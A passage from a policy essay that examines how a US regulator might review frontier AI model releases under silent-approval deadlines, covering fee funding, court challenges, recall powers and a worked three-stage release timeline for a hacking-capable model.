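Combined with silent approval, such a standard would make it much harder to object once the deadline passed. The day before, a reviewer could object because the developer's safety tests were too thin, but the day after, she would need proof of an imminent catastrophe. Congress could avoid this by keeping the earlier standard in force until the reviewer finished, perhaps for no more than 90 days. The FDA has much the same power to stop a drug trial just after its 30-day review period ends as just before.

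A developer can technically recall a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic turned its models off within hours in the June episode, which Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* calls a recall. But De Mooy points out that this affected every customer who depended on them. A regulator will hesitate to switch off a tool that hospitals and banks use, so a legal power to recall may weaken in practice as the number of users grows.

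### Paying for the reviewers

Funding the reviewer through fees could make it harder for Congress to deregulate by cutting the reviewer's budget. If five developers equally split the $100 million that Khan mentions, each would pay $20 million a year. That is 4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million from AI, and a much smaller share for the largest companies. The fee should scale with revenue to spare startups. A company should also owe it whether or not it gets permission, because a fee charged only on approval would give the reviewer a financial reason to approve, as the patent office's fee for issuing patents does.

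An agency funded by fees may become too friendly with the companies that pay them. Anthropic raises the related problem that developers might shop for the most lenient private evaluator. It suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and having government agencies assign highly rated ones to developers at random. Both ideas would also help if CAISI hired outside teams during busy months.

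Congress could also make the default depend on CAISI's capacity. OpenAI wants mandatory evaluations to begin only once CAISI has the expertise and staff to do them, and the same condition could apply to silent approval. Silence might count as consent only while CAISI finished at least 80 percent of its reviews on time. Whenever the share was lower, developers would have to wait for an answer, which would give them a reason to lobby for a well-staffed agency. CAISI could miss deadlines on purpose to regain its veto, so someone outside the agency would have to audit the figures.

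### What could a court do?

Judges should be able to review both objections and approvals that result from silence. Anthropic proposes an expedited procedure for objections, and the Center for American Progress wants any attempt to restrict a model to be open to challenge in court, with a possible override by Congress.

Approval by silence is harder for a court to review because there are no reasons to examine. Congress partly solved this problem for tied votes on electricity prices by treating a tie as an order that people can challenge. It could treat a silent AI approval the same way and limit judges to ordering that the review be finished by a certain date. The model would stay available unless the challenger showed evidence of serious harm. Judges wouldn't have to decide for themselves whether a model was safe, which they are poorly equipped to do.

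The law would also need to let outsiders sue. If only developers could sue, courts would in practice review objections but not approvals given by silence, because a developer won't challenge its own approval.

### One model, three stages

Suppose a developer has a new model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The developer wants to give the model to 5,000 vetted users, then open it to the general public, and finally publish the weights. The lengths of the review periods below are illustrative.

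| Stage | Clock | If the regulator doesn't answer | Power to recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 vetted users | 15 days, no extension | Access may begin | Regulator can suspend access the same day, with written reasons |
| General access on the developer's servers | 45 days, plus one extension of up to 45 | Access may begin, but only if reviewers finished their work on the first stage | Same power, on the same grounds as before the deadline, until the review is done |
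| Downloadable weights | 90 days, as a target deadline | Weights stay private | Regulator can close the official download, but copies remain |

The developer files for the first stage on January 4, 2027, and the clock runs out on January 19. Fifteen days is too short for a full evaluation, but reviewers mainly need to check that the developer knows who the users are and can cut off their access. The limit of 5,000 has to be binding, or the developer could hand out the model as loosely as Merrell did thalidomide.

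Suppose reviewers finish reviewing the first stage in February, and the developer files for general access on March 1. On April 15 the regulator publishes an extension because its test of the model's hacking ability has broken down. The extension ends on May 30 with the test still unfinished, so the developer may launch. If reviewers had not finished the first stage either, the model would have to wait, because two silent approvals in a row would release it to millions of people before anyone had completed a review.

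The developer applies to publish the weights on July 1. The 90 days end on September 29 without an answer, and nothing happens. This table shows what each party could do the day after each deadline.

| Party | January 20, vetted users | May 31, general access | September 30, weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Admit the 5,000 users | Open the model to everyone with the safeguards it described | Keep selling access, claim a partial refund of its fee, and sue for a decision |
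| Regulator | Keep testing; suspend access | Keep testing; suspend access, though at a higher political cost | Approve, refuse or ask for more tests |
| Congress | Ask why the review is late | Ask the same, with a public extension on record | Hear from an annoyed developer; add staff in time to matter |
| Rivals and outside evaluators | Send in findings; ask a court to order a finished review | The same, and test the public version themselves | Send in findings before anything irreversible happens |
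| The public | Read the notice and comment | Use the model or avoid it; report incidents | Comment while the weights are still private |

If silence permitted the third stage too, the last column would change greatly. By the evening of September 30, people all over the world could have copied the weights, and some would be removing the safeguards. The regulator could publish a warning, and rivals could build on the model. Congress could hire more reviewers, but they would come too late for this release.

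If the developer uses every day of the first two clocks and the regulator meets its target on the third, the stages add up to 195 days of waiting, not counting the time between filings.

Waiting hurts companies whose only product is downloadable weights the most, because they can't sell access in the meantime. Many are the small, open-source developers that silent approval should help. The White House largely left these developers out of its August preview. Letting such a company run the first two stages through a cloud provider would partly solve the problem. The company would earn some money, and reviewers would learn how people use the model before anyone could download it.
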